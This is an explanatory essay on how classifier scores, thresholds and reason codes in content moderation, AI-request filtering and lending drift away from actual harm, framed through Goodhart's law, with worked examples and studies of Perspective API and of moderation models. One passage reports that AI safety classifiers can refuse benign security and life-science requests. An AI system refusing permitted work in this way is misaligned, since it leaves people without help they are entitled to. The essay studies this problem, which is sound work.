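# Goodhart's law in automated enforcement: when classifier scores and reason codes stop tracking harm

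## How automated enforcement turns a judgement of harm into a score, a threshold and a reason code

Automated enforcement uses software to decide whether a post, request or application breaks a rule, and to act on the result. Social media platforms use it to remove posts, AI companies to block misuse of their models, and lenders to refuse loans. In most such systems, a classifier, which is a statistical model that sorts items into categories, gives each item a score, usually a number from 0 to 1. The software acts when the score reaches a chosen threshold. It then records a reason code, a standard category or phrase given as the reason for the decision.

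The score and the reason code are both proxies, recorded in place of something an organisation cannot observe directly. The score stands in for harm, the damage a rule is meant to prevent, and the reason code for the true ground of the decision. A proxy tends to stop tracking what it stands for once decisions or incentives depend on it. Economists call this tendency Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

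### One post, from upload to appeal

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free classifier that the company offers to developers, includes an example in which a still from a war film scores 0.86 in the category "violence". Suppose a user posts that still on a large social platform.

A platform may worry that a post will distress people who did not choose to see killing, or encourage others to imitate it. Neither harm has occurred when the post is uploaded, and whether either does depends on who sees it. So the platform writes a rule about something a reader can check in the post itself, such as a ban on images of death, violence or injury. It then judges posts by the rule's wording instead of by harm, and the two overlap only in part. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which the British communications regulator Ofcom based on two years of discussions with six providers,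 gives spam as an example of banned content that may annoy without harming. It also notes that some users consider certain content harmful even though no rule forbids it. Redrafting the rule changes which errors result. A broad ban catches war films, while a ban on "gratuitous" violence may spare them but lets more borderline material through and requires moderators to agree on what "gratuitous" means.

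Public rules are usually too loose to produce that kind of agreement, so some providers write longer internal guidelines, with definitions and exceptions that they may never publish. People then use the guidelines to label sample posts as violating or not. Each label records one person's reading of the guidelines on one day, but the later steps use it in place of the policy.

Training then adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. This process doesn't use the text of the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the rule from what the "unsafe" examples have in common and how they differ from the "safe" ones. The classifier therefore applies a pattern from the examples instead of the rule itself. If most of the training images with uniforms, smoke and blood were labelled "violating", those features will raise the score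 of a staged scene as well as a real one. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a harder case with three nearly identical images. The first shows a false headline about public health, the second is a screenshot of the first, and the third changes two words, which makes the headline true. A person can easily tell which headlines are false, but a system that works by resemblance may remove the true one or miss the screenshot.

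Newer models can skip the training labels. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy as input and reason from it, so a developer can change the rule without retraining. Evaluating the models still requires labels, though. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that comparison depends on test items that someone has labelled. Meta began moving towards what it calls AI-first enforcement in 2026, and its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a test before deployment that compares each model's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. Human verdicts still represent the policy in that test, but they are used for evaluation instead of training.

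The next step replaces a verdict with a number. OpenAI's classifier returns thirteen scores for each item, and the war-film frame scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and almost zero in every other category. OpenAI defines each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category. The score doesn't measure severity, so a staged death and a real execution could both score 0.86. The classifier is right that the film frame depicts violence, but its score doesn't measure whether the image harms anyone.

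Some designers have aimed closer to harm. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment by its effect, as one likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score still predicts how people would perceive a comment, which is easier to collect labels for than what the comment does to them. (The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

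A threshold then converts the confidence score into a yes or a no. The same film frame stays up with a threshold of 0.9 and comes down with a threshold of 0.8. At Meta, one model makes the prediction and a separate system chooses the action, such as deleting the post, demoting it (showing it to fewer people) or sending it to a human reviewer. Providers often reserve automatic removal for the most confident flags and leave the other posts for a moderator, in many cases still visible while they wait. Severity can be estimated separately at this stage. Ofcom reports that Meta orders its review queue by how likely a violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how serious the harm could be. The share of removals that are automated varies widely between rules. At Pinterest, in the last quarter of 2022, fully automated tools accounted for 99% of removals for spam and 3% of those for self-harm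 and harmful behaviour.

If the frame is removed, its owner receives a notice with a reason code such as "violence". The code identifies the category whose score crossed the threshold. The owner gets this code instead of an explanation of why the score was high, which may have been because of the smoke.

The owner of a removed post can usually appeal. A reviewer then upholds the removal or restores the post, and the platform treats that decision as correct. Because the reviewer consults the same policy, the review can catch a misapplied rule but cannot establish whether the post would have hurt anybody. It also normally happens only when somebody complains.

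### The same chain in AI services and lending

AI companies apply a version of this process to requests made to their models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents how safety classifiers on the company's Claude models can decline a request and return a category code, such as "cyber" for requests that could enable malware or "bio" for dangerous laboratory methods. The same page acknowledges that benign security work and beneficial life-science work can trigger these codes. When a refusal fits no named category, the code is empty. Harm is less immediate here than on a social platform, because exploit code damages no one until somebody runs it, and the provider will often not find out if they do. One of the codes, "frontier_llm", covers help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, so a rule in such a system need not concern public harm.

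In lending, the harm is the loss when a borrower does not repay. The lender's policy defines default as, say, ninety days without a payment. A model trained on past loans labelled by that definition estimates each applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses applicants above a cut-off. Refused applicants get a standard phrase such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested"; in the United States the law requires lenders to give specific reasons. Lenders have an advantage over platforms because they eventually learn whether the people they accepted repaid, whereas a platform seldom learns what effect a post had after leaving it up.

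### What moving the threshold trades

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 10,000 are harmful. For simplicity, assume the harmful posts are exactly the ones that break the rule. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier removes 7,000 harmful posts and 1,980 harmless ones.

Three standard measures follow from these (invented) figures:

- Prevalence is the share of all posts that is harmful: 10,000 in 1,000,000, or 1%.
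- Precision is the share of removed posts that truly break the rule: 7,000 of 8,980, or 78%.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removes: 7,000 of 10,000, or 70%.

The table adds two other settings for the same classifier, also invented.

| Threshold | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8,000 | 4,950 | 62% | 80% |
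| 0.90 | 7,000 | 1,980 | 78% | 70% |
| 0.97 | 5,000 | 495 | 91% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 removes another 1,000 harmful posts and another 2,970 harmless ones, or about three harmless posts for each harmful one. Raising it to 0.97 keeps 1,485 more harmless posts online, but also 2,000 more harmful ones. Which setting is best depends on how many wrongful removals are acceptable to avoid one harm, which the classifier's scores can't settle. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described this trade-off in January 2025 when he announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He said Meta would catch less bad material but remove fewer posts by mistake.

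Precision also depends on prevalence. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier removes only 0.2% of harmless posts, but because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, these mistakes make up 22% of all removals. If the number of harmful posts fell to 1,000 a day and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would remove 700 harmful posts and about 2,000 harmless ones each day, and precision would drop to 26%.

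Prevalence depends on whether posts or views are counted. After the removals at the 0.9 threshold, the 3,000 remaining harmful posts make up 0.3% of the posts left. If each drew ten times as many views as an ordinary post, they would account for about 2.9% of views. Ofcom notes that some providers, including Facebook and YouTube, publish prevalence measures based on views.

Calibration is the match between scores and observed frequencies. In a calibrated system, about 80% of the posts with a score of 0.8 break the rule, and at least 90% of the posts at or above 0.9 do. Here the figure for posts at or above 0.9 is 78%, so the scores overstate the likelihood of a violation. The table shows a larger gap between 0.8 and 0.9, where about a quarter of the posts (1,000 of 3,970) are harmful. A classifier like this can still be useful, because it ranks posts in roughly the right order and the platform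 can pick a threshold by counting results. But somebody may read 0.9 as "90% likely", or keep the old threshold after the model behind the score has changed. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading its classifier and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

These percentages describe a classifier on one day, whereas Goodhart was describing what happens to such relationships once someone uses them for control. In the early 1970s central banks adopted money supply targets to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to incomes and prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will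 tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted encyclopedia entry, he recalls the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording fits a safety team with a quarterly goal for prevalence. Goodhart's wider wording also covers a removal threshold, which uses a statistical regularity for control even if nobody has set a target. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) add in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that training a model already means optimising a measure, so the risk is present before anyone acts on a score.

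*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a metric and a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and who selects every state of the world where M is at least c. A platform's removal rule has the same form: G is harm, M is the classifier score and c is the removal threshold.

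Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If the metric M equals the goal G plus a random error, selecting for high M also selects for large errors, so among the selected cases G falls short of M on average. For example, a harmless joke crosses the 0.9 threshold because its phrasing resembles threats in the training data. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

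In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between score and harm holds over the ordinary range but fails at the extremes, either because the model was too simple or because different processes operate there. A classifier trained on everyday quarrels might give its highest score of the week to a court transcript that quotes many threats. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as selection gets stronger.

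Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. For example, if a platform masks a list of slurs before it scores each post, the scores fall, but the person under attack still reads the same insult with asterisks in it. This can happen even if nobody cheats or misunderstands the original relationship between score and harm.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Drug sellers replace product names with emoji, so the scores drop while sales continue. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the regulator creates the problem with an incentive, as in the possibly legendary story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. A platform that paid reviewers for each removal would run the same risk.

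The four often occur together. If the number of posts above 0.9 halves in a month, the cause may be a drop in abuse, the masking or the emoji, and the scores alone do not show which.

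## Why a score parts from harm when nobody is gaming it

People can evade a classifier by masking slurs or using emoji for drugs, but its scores can also fail to track harm when nobody is trying to evade it. Acting on the highest-scoring posts selects those whose scores are mistakenly high along with those that are harmful. The classifier may have learned to detect something other than the harm its users care about. A score that tracked harm when engineers set the threshold may stop doing so as the model, the policy and the language change.

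### Selecting on a noisy score

Regressional Goodhart, the variant that noise alone can cause, can be described with a formula. Suppose each post has a true level of harm G, and the classifier returns M = G + error. Assume that G and the error are independent and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, so a positive G means more harm than average. Because a score limited to the range 0 to 1 can't be normally distributed, M is best read as the raw number a classifier computes before converting it to that range.

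To find the harm to expect at a given score, guess that G is about b × M and look for the best b. The covariance of G with M is var(G), because the error is independent of G, and the variance of M is var(G) + var(error). What the guess leaves over, G − bM, therefore has a covariance with M of var(G) − b(var(G) + var(error)). That is zero when b = var(G)/(var(G) + var(error)). For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence, so with this b the leftover part averages zero whatever M is. Hence:

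E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(error))

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a post with a raw score of 4 has an expected harm of 2, and the other 2 is noise. The fraction also equals the square of the correlation between M and G. Even when a classifier's output correlates with harm at 0.9, noise makes up 19% of an extreme score on average.

If everything is measured in standard deviations of G and the variances remain equal, the top 1% of posts by M have an average raw score of 3.8 and an average harm of 1.9. If the platform could rank posts by harm, its top 1% would have an average harm of 2.7. Selecting by M therefore works less well than one would expect from the scores, but it does work, and expected harm always rises with M.

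The ranking inside the selected group suffers more. The correlation between M and G is 0.71 across all posts, 0.30 within the top 1%, and 0.22 within the top 0.01%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that in this normal case the correlation goes to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. If a safety team checks its classifier on a random sample and then uses the same scores to order its most urgent cases, the ordering will be much poorer than the check indicated.

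### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are uncommon under a power law but far rarer under a normal distribution. If the density of the error falls as x to the power −3.5, for example, errors above a given size are only about 5.7 times as common as errors above twice that size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this difference between the distributions can reverse the relationship between score and goal.

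The reason is how far an error above a threshold tends to exceed it. As the threshold rises, the expected excess shrinks for normal errors, stays the same for exponential errors, and grows in proportion to the threshold for power-law errors. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1, the cut-off is M = 10, and the errors follow the power law above. A harmless post needs an error of at least 10 to reach the cut-off, and the harmless posts that reach it have an average score of 16.7. A post with the maximum harm needs an error of only 9, and the average score of those that reach the cut-off is 16.0. Among posts past the cut-off, the harmless ones therefore score higher on average, and the correlation between score and harm is negative.

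When harm and error both have power-law tails, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If extreme harm is more common than extreme error, the top scores become an almost perfect guide to harm. If extreme error is more common, score and harm are negatively correlated among the top scores. This reversal can be limited to extremely high scores. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, where the spread of the errors is 1/256 of the spread of the goal, it begins only at about the top one item in four million. On a platform with a million posts a day, that is one post every four days.

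When the goal has an upper limit, as in the 0-to-1 example, problems start at much looser thresholds. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The platform in the earlier example removes 0.9% of its posts, so no realistic classifier would meet that standard if its errors followed a power law.

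It is an open question whether feedback between an algorithm and its users creates heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that it does, and they support the idea with a small simulation. A recommender serves content to a user whose stated taste drifts towards what they have already consumed, and the measure used to choose the recommender underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the goal correlate at 0.8. The setting that scores highest on the measure, at 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score of any setting is 56,539. They call the example suggestive but warn against treating it as compelling evidence.

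Final moderation scores fall between 0 and 1, so they can't take extreme values. The theorem seems more relevant to review queues ordered by predicted reach, because a few posts get enormous audiences and forecasts of reach can be wrong by similarly large amounts.

### Errors that depend on the harm

All of this assumes that the error is independent of the harm, but classifier errors usually have causes. The court transcript full of quoted threats gets a large error because it looks like abuse and isn't. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and sorts the outcomes by what happens to the goal as selection tightens. In the "no Goodhart" case, the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the "benign" case, the correlation between the measure and the goal fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum.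 In the "weak" case, the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and in the "strong" case, it sinks to its minimum. By these definitions, the power-law example with harm between 0 and 1 is only weak, because under extreme selection the average harm falls back to that of posts picked at random.

For normal variables with covariance c between the goal (here, harm) and the error, the fraction in the selection formula becomes (var(G) + c)/(var(G) + var(error) + 2c). If harm has a variance of 2 and error a variance of 1, the fraction is 0.67 when c is zero, as in the earlier version, 0.63 when c is 0.5, and 0.75 when c is −0.5. A negative covariance means that the classifier tends to underrate the worst posts, so a post that still scores high is probably very harmful. As long as harm varies more than the error, the outcome is benign for any covariance.

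Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct an example of the strong form of Goodhart's law. The goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy one, and large errors occur mostly where the goal is close to zero. Raising the cut-off then drives the average goal towards zero. Doubling the cut-off divides the average goal by four if the error's tail exponent is 3, and by eight if it is 4. A lighter error tail therefore does more damage, the reverse of what happens when the goal and error are independent. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But a classifier that gives its highest scores to harmless text with an alarming vocabulary also makes its large errors where the actual harm is close to zero.

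### What Perspective API measured

More labels and a bigger model can reduce noise, but they can't help if the labels describe the wrong thing. The best-documented case is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. In 2021 Jigsaw announced that the service was handling 500 million requests a day, and that the gaming platform FACEIT used its toxicity score to issue warnings and bans, with appeal to a human moderator. The documentation for Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for news sites' comment software, describes a simpler rule that rejects any comment whose score exceeds a threshold, by default 0.8.

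*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the service and finds a gap at almost every step between the idea of toxicity and the score. The gaps start with the definition of a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Toxic comments often have the opposite effect. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. They also cite *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), which found that toxic conversations had larger, deeper reply trees. The same insult can drive one reader away and draw another in, so its effect doesn't depend on the text alone.

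The labelling instructions didn't match the definition either. The definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave. The instructions let raters apply the label if either condition was met. Coarse banter between friends who don't intend to leave falls outside the definition, but a rater following the instructions could mark it toxic, and the model learned from the ratings.

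The choice of training comments also introduced errors. People who attack a group tend to name it, so the names of frequently attacked groups appeared disproportionately in the toxic examples. In slides by Jigsaw, a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82. A site using the Coral default would have rejected that sentence. To balance the examples, Jigsaw added text from Wikipedia articles, which it assumed to be non-toxic. Hartmann and colleagues credit the company for publishing the failure, which is rare among commercial providers. Later studies still found that Perspective flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. Outsiders could measure these disparities but couldn't trace their cause, because Jigsaw didn't document who the raters were or exactly what they had done.

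The choice of raters can change whether a comment is labeled toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment, and those from groups historically at risk of it, were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A single score for everyone has to average over these differences or favor some raters' judgments.

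Perspective also scored each text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reported a test in which the service correctly classified at most 18.4% of posts that denounced hate speech by quoting it or referring to it directly. Scores also varied by language. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

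The meaning of a score also depends on how common toxic comments are on a site. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic, a common reading that a GitHub user quoted. Jigsaw normalised the score on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, and almost no comment section looks like that. Suppose 0.8 did mean an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset. The score would then raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, multiplying them by four. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, the same score from the same classifier would raise the same comment's odds from 1:99 to 4:99, or about a 4% chance. If 10% of comments were toxic, the chance would be 31%.

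Researchers often used the score for concepts Jigsaw had never claimed to measure. Hartmann and colleagues report a 2025 test by Gervais and colleagues, who compared Perspective scores for tweets from members of the US Congress with hand-coded judgements of political incivility. They measured agreement with F1, which combines precision and recall into a figure between 0 and 1 that is low if either is low. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the poor match.

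Perspective did better against its own definition. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* asked crowd workers to label random tweets using Jigsaw's wording, tuned the threshold on 600 of them and got an F1 of 0.63 on the rest. F1 depends partly on how common the target is, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if much of the failure came from measuring the wrong concept. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) offers similar evidence from broadcast news, where guests can be contemptuous of each other without using a word that looks toxic. Across transcripts, Perspective's scores correlated with human ratings of incivility at just 0.29 and barely changed until the raters found a segment strongly uncivil.

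Perspective may not have been unusually bad. Hartmann and colleagues point out that it beat academic hate-speech models in realistic tests and that its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

### Whether language models do better with context

Language models can take a written policy and use far more context than Perspective's classifier could, so they might be expected to close the gap. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tests this on reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. The same word can be an attack or a greeting, so a filter that reacts to the word alone will remove both.

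Chance and Chang tested moderation systems on 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and the majority label was treated as correct. The test covered four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), with Perspective as a baseline. Chance and Chang used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the majority label, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The values ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly all were negative and the highest was 0.04.

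Raw accuracy makes these poor results look better than they are. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Most of the newer systems scored higher on F1 than Perspective, which was near the bottom, but none agreed reliably with the community. Being built for moderation made no consistent difference.

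LlamaGuard 3 also put reclaimed and derogatory posts in the same hate category, despite having a written policy. The policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for their personal characteristics, which on a plain reading excludes friendly use of reclaimed terms within the group.

Adding explicit definitions helped four of the models and made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when Chance and Chang added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for both reclaimed and derogatory uses, by an average of 0.13 and 0.06 respectively. For the n-word, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. Much of the F1 gain came from this general drop in scores, and a higher threshold would also have produced that part of the gain. The lower scores also increased the risk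 of missing real attacks.

These results should be discounted somewhat. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt given to the models didn't include that assumption, so some of the disagreement arises because they were asked different questions. WildGuard is designed to screen requests to chatbots, so Chance and Chang had to translate its "harmful request" flag into "derogatory". The annotators also didn't always agree with each other. Most of the systems date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Even a larger model would still have difficulty, because a post often contains no evidence of who wrote it.

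### Drift in the model, the policy and the language

A score that matches harm well in January can match it badly in December because of drift, a change over time in what a score, threshold or code means in practice. The provider, the rule-makers or the people who post can cause it.

Changes by the provider are the easiest to demonstrate, because anyone who kept the old scores can submit the same text again. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues did this in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). They used RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset for testing whether language models produce toxic text. It contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's score range, each split into a prompt and a continuation. In the published data, 21,744 prompts had a toxicity score above 0.5. When the researchers rescored the prompts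 in February 2023, only 11,676 did, a fall of 46%, although the paper gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way. The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

Some of that fall would have happened under almost any retraining. The dataset consists of sentences chosen because the old model scored them highly, so it includes a disproportionate number that the old model scored too high by mistake. A new model with different errors would score those sentences lower on average, even if it were no more lenient overall.

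Pozzobon and colleagues also have evidence that avoids this problem. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, used Perspective to grade text from 37 models, and nobody had chosen that text for its scores. Rescoring the same text changed the results of 13 models and caused 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. HELM had been running for only about six months. Jigsaw announced updates through a mailing list, but told users that it couldn't announce every one and that scores might change without notice.

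A website with a fixed threshold would have been exposed to the same shifts. If a retrained model gives lower scores, fewer comments cross 0.8 and the site removes less, even though its settings, policy and users' behaviour haven't changed. The moderators might well conclude that the discussion had become more civil. They can't easily tell whether the comments or the model changed unless the site has recorded which model version produced each score.

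That study describes Perspective as it was in early 2023. Researchers continued to rely on the service after that. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used it in May 2026 to score posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Once it closes, nobody will be able to repeat Pozzobon and colleagues' comparison, because there will be no current model to compare with the old scores. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to give people who build a successor a fixed baseline. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and it isn't offering help with migration.

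Many users are moving to language models. A reply on the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, says customers already use an AI triage feature to do Perspective's job. Switching to a language model doesn't by itself prevent unannounced changes to the model. OpenAI offers its moderation service under the name "omni-moderation-latest", and Hartmann and colleagues object that the model behind that name may change. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* took a more careful approach. For a run on 23 May 2026, it used a prompt that defined four levels of incivility in words, and it used GPT-4.1, a name that pointed to a single dated version from April 2025. The definition was therefore open to inspection, and the model stayed the same throughout the run. A provider can still withdraw a dated version, as Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective.

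A score can stop tracking harm when a platform changes its policy without retraining its classifier. Suppose a platform replaces its ban on violent images with a ban on gratuitous ones. A classifier trained on the old labels will still give the image from the war film 0.86, which is correct only under the old rule. Hartmann and colleagues note that several platforms have loosened their content rules since 2024, and each such change makes some older labels wrong. A model that takes the policy as input applies the new rule at once, but the edit may also change scores in ways nobody intended. The statement about reclaimed language added to ShieldGemma's policy also lowered the scores of real attacks. If the threshold stays fixed at 0.5, an edit like that changes how strictly the platform enforces the rest of the rule.

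New slurs appear, old ones are reclaimed, and slang spreads from one group to another, whatever the platform does. Chance and Chang expect such terms to change faster than anyone updates the systems that interpret them, and they point out that a definition in a prompt is as static as a training set. The meaning of a model's scores can therefore change even when the model doesn't. Hartmann and colleagues accept that evolving slurs and coded language gave Jigsaw good reason to retrain Perspective, but they object to the lack of version numbers and change logs. Frequent retraining keeps a model current with the language, but the platform may then be unable to compare this month's scores with last month's.

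### Learning only from what was flagged

Retraining needs fresh labels, and the old classifier often determines which posts get them. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, in which the outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision selected.

If reviewers at the platform from the earlier example check everything the classifier removes at a threshold of 0.9, they label 8,980 posts, 7,000 of them harmful. The 3,000 harmful posts that the classifier missed get no label, so the reviewers can calculate precision (78%) but not recall.

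Suppose a new piece of abusive slang adds 1,000 harmful posts a day, and the classifier scores them all at about 0.3. Removals stay at 8,980 and precision at 78%. Recall falls from 70% to 64%, because 11,000 posts are now harmful and the platform still catches 7,000, but the reviewed sample doesn't change. If engineers retrain on that sample, the next model will probably miss the slang too, because the sample contains no examples of it. The model will get better at separating harmful from harmless posts among those that already look suspicious. The sample is also 78% harmful, against about 1% of all posts, so a model trained on it without correction will overstate the risk of ordinary posts, much as the model trained on Perspective's balanced dataset did. The blind spot lasts until the platform gets labels from elsewhere, for example from a random sample of posts that the classifier left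 alone.

User reports and appeals supply some of the missing labels, but only when somebody objects. Members of a closed group that shares abusive material have no reason to report it. Corrections from customers can also be one-sided. Google's technical description of Perspective mentions a function that let users submit better scores to improve the service. A moderator whose queue contains only high-scoring comments can correct the false alarms but never sees the misses, so that moderator's corrections would tend to push scores down.

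Hartmann and colleagues describe a related loop in the development of language models. Developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and researchers then used it to grade the models trained on the rest. If the filter wrongly discarded text in African-American English, the models had less of it to learn from, and the test couldn't reveal the loss because the grader had the same errors as the filter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue more generally that an algorithm that changes its surroundings once deployed also changes the data it later receives, so a good result on a fixed historical dataset is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

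In lending, the undetected mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid, because a bank sees repayments only from the applicants it accepts. If the model gives every applicant in some occupation a high risk of default, the bank refuses them all and never collects the repayment records that could prove the model wrong.

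## How the people being scored adapt to the classifier

A bank that refuses everyone in one occupation gives those applicants a reason to describe their jobs differently. People who know or guess which features a classifier responds to can change those features, and they have a motive to do so whenever the change is less of a burden than the refusal or removal it avoids. Computer scientists model this as a game to work out who changes, how the enforcer should respond and who ends up worse off.

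### A game in two moves

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. After seeing it, Contestant may change the input, at a cost that both players know. Jury wants the verdict on the changed input to match the truth about the original. Contestant's payoff is the benefit of a favourable verdict minus the cost of the change. Because Jury commits to a rule first, it can predict Contestant's response and choose a rule that allows for it.

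"Strategic Classification" opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so an admissions model might use it. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the model can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

In moderation, the platform is the Jury and the user posting is the Contestant. Suppose a user gains 1 unit of utility when a post escapes removal, and loses 20 units per point of score reduction, or 0.2 for a reduction of 0.01. The platform announces a threshold of 0.90. A user whose post scores s loses 20 × (s − 0.90) by getting it just below the threshold, which is worthwhile if that loss is less than 1, meaning s is below 0.95. Users with posts between 0.90 and 0.95 therefore move them under the threshold, and the platform catches only the posts that started at 0.95 or above.

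A platform that foresees this can announce a threshold of 0.85 instead. Authors who start between 0.85 and 0.90 will lower their scores to get under it, while those who start at 0.90 or above can't do so for less than 1. The platform then removes exactly the posts it would have removed at 0.90 if nobody had reacted.

Such a rule is easy to find here because the cost depends only on a value for the starting point and a value for the end point. For these "separable" costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that learns from labelled examples and gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it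 only slightly and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. However, the test simulated the spammers' reactions with a cost model, so it doesn't show how real spammers would have adapted.

### Who pays for the stricter threshold

The threshold of 0.85 restores the old catch by making everyone whose post scores between 0.85 and 0.90 rewrite it, and most of those people have done nothing harmful. In the earlier example, 2,970 harmless posts and 1,000 harmful ones scored between 0.80 and 0.90. If they are spread evenly, 1,485 of the harmless posts and 500 of the harmful ones score above 0.85. Each author loses 0.5 on average by rewriting. The people who wrote the harmless posts together lose about 740 a day, as much as if the platform had deleted 740 of their posts.

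Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the social burden. They define it as the average cost a deserving person would have to bear to get the right verdict, whether or not the person bears it. They prove that any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the rule an institution would use if nobody gamed must also impose a higher burden. The proof assumes that looking like a better candidate always costs more than looking like a worse one. The most accurate rule is also the most burdensome of those worth considering, so they argue that institutions should often accept some loss of accuracy to reduce the burden. Creditworthy Americans already bear this kind of burden when they try to raise their credit scores by opening credit lines they may not need.

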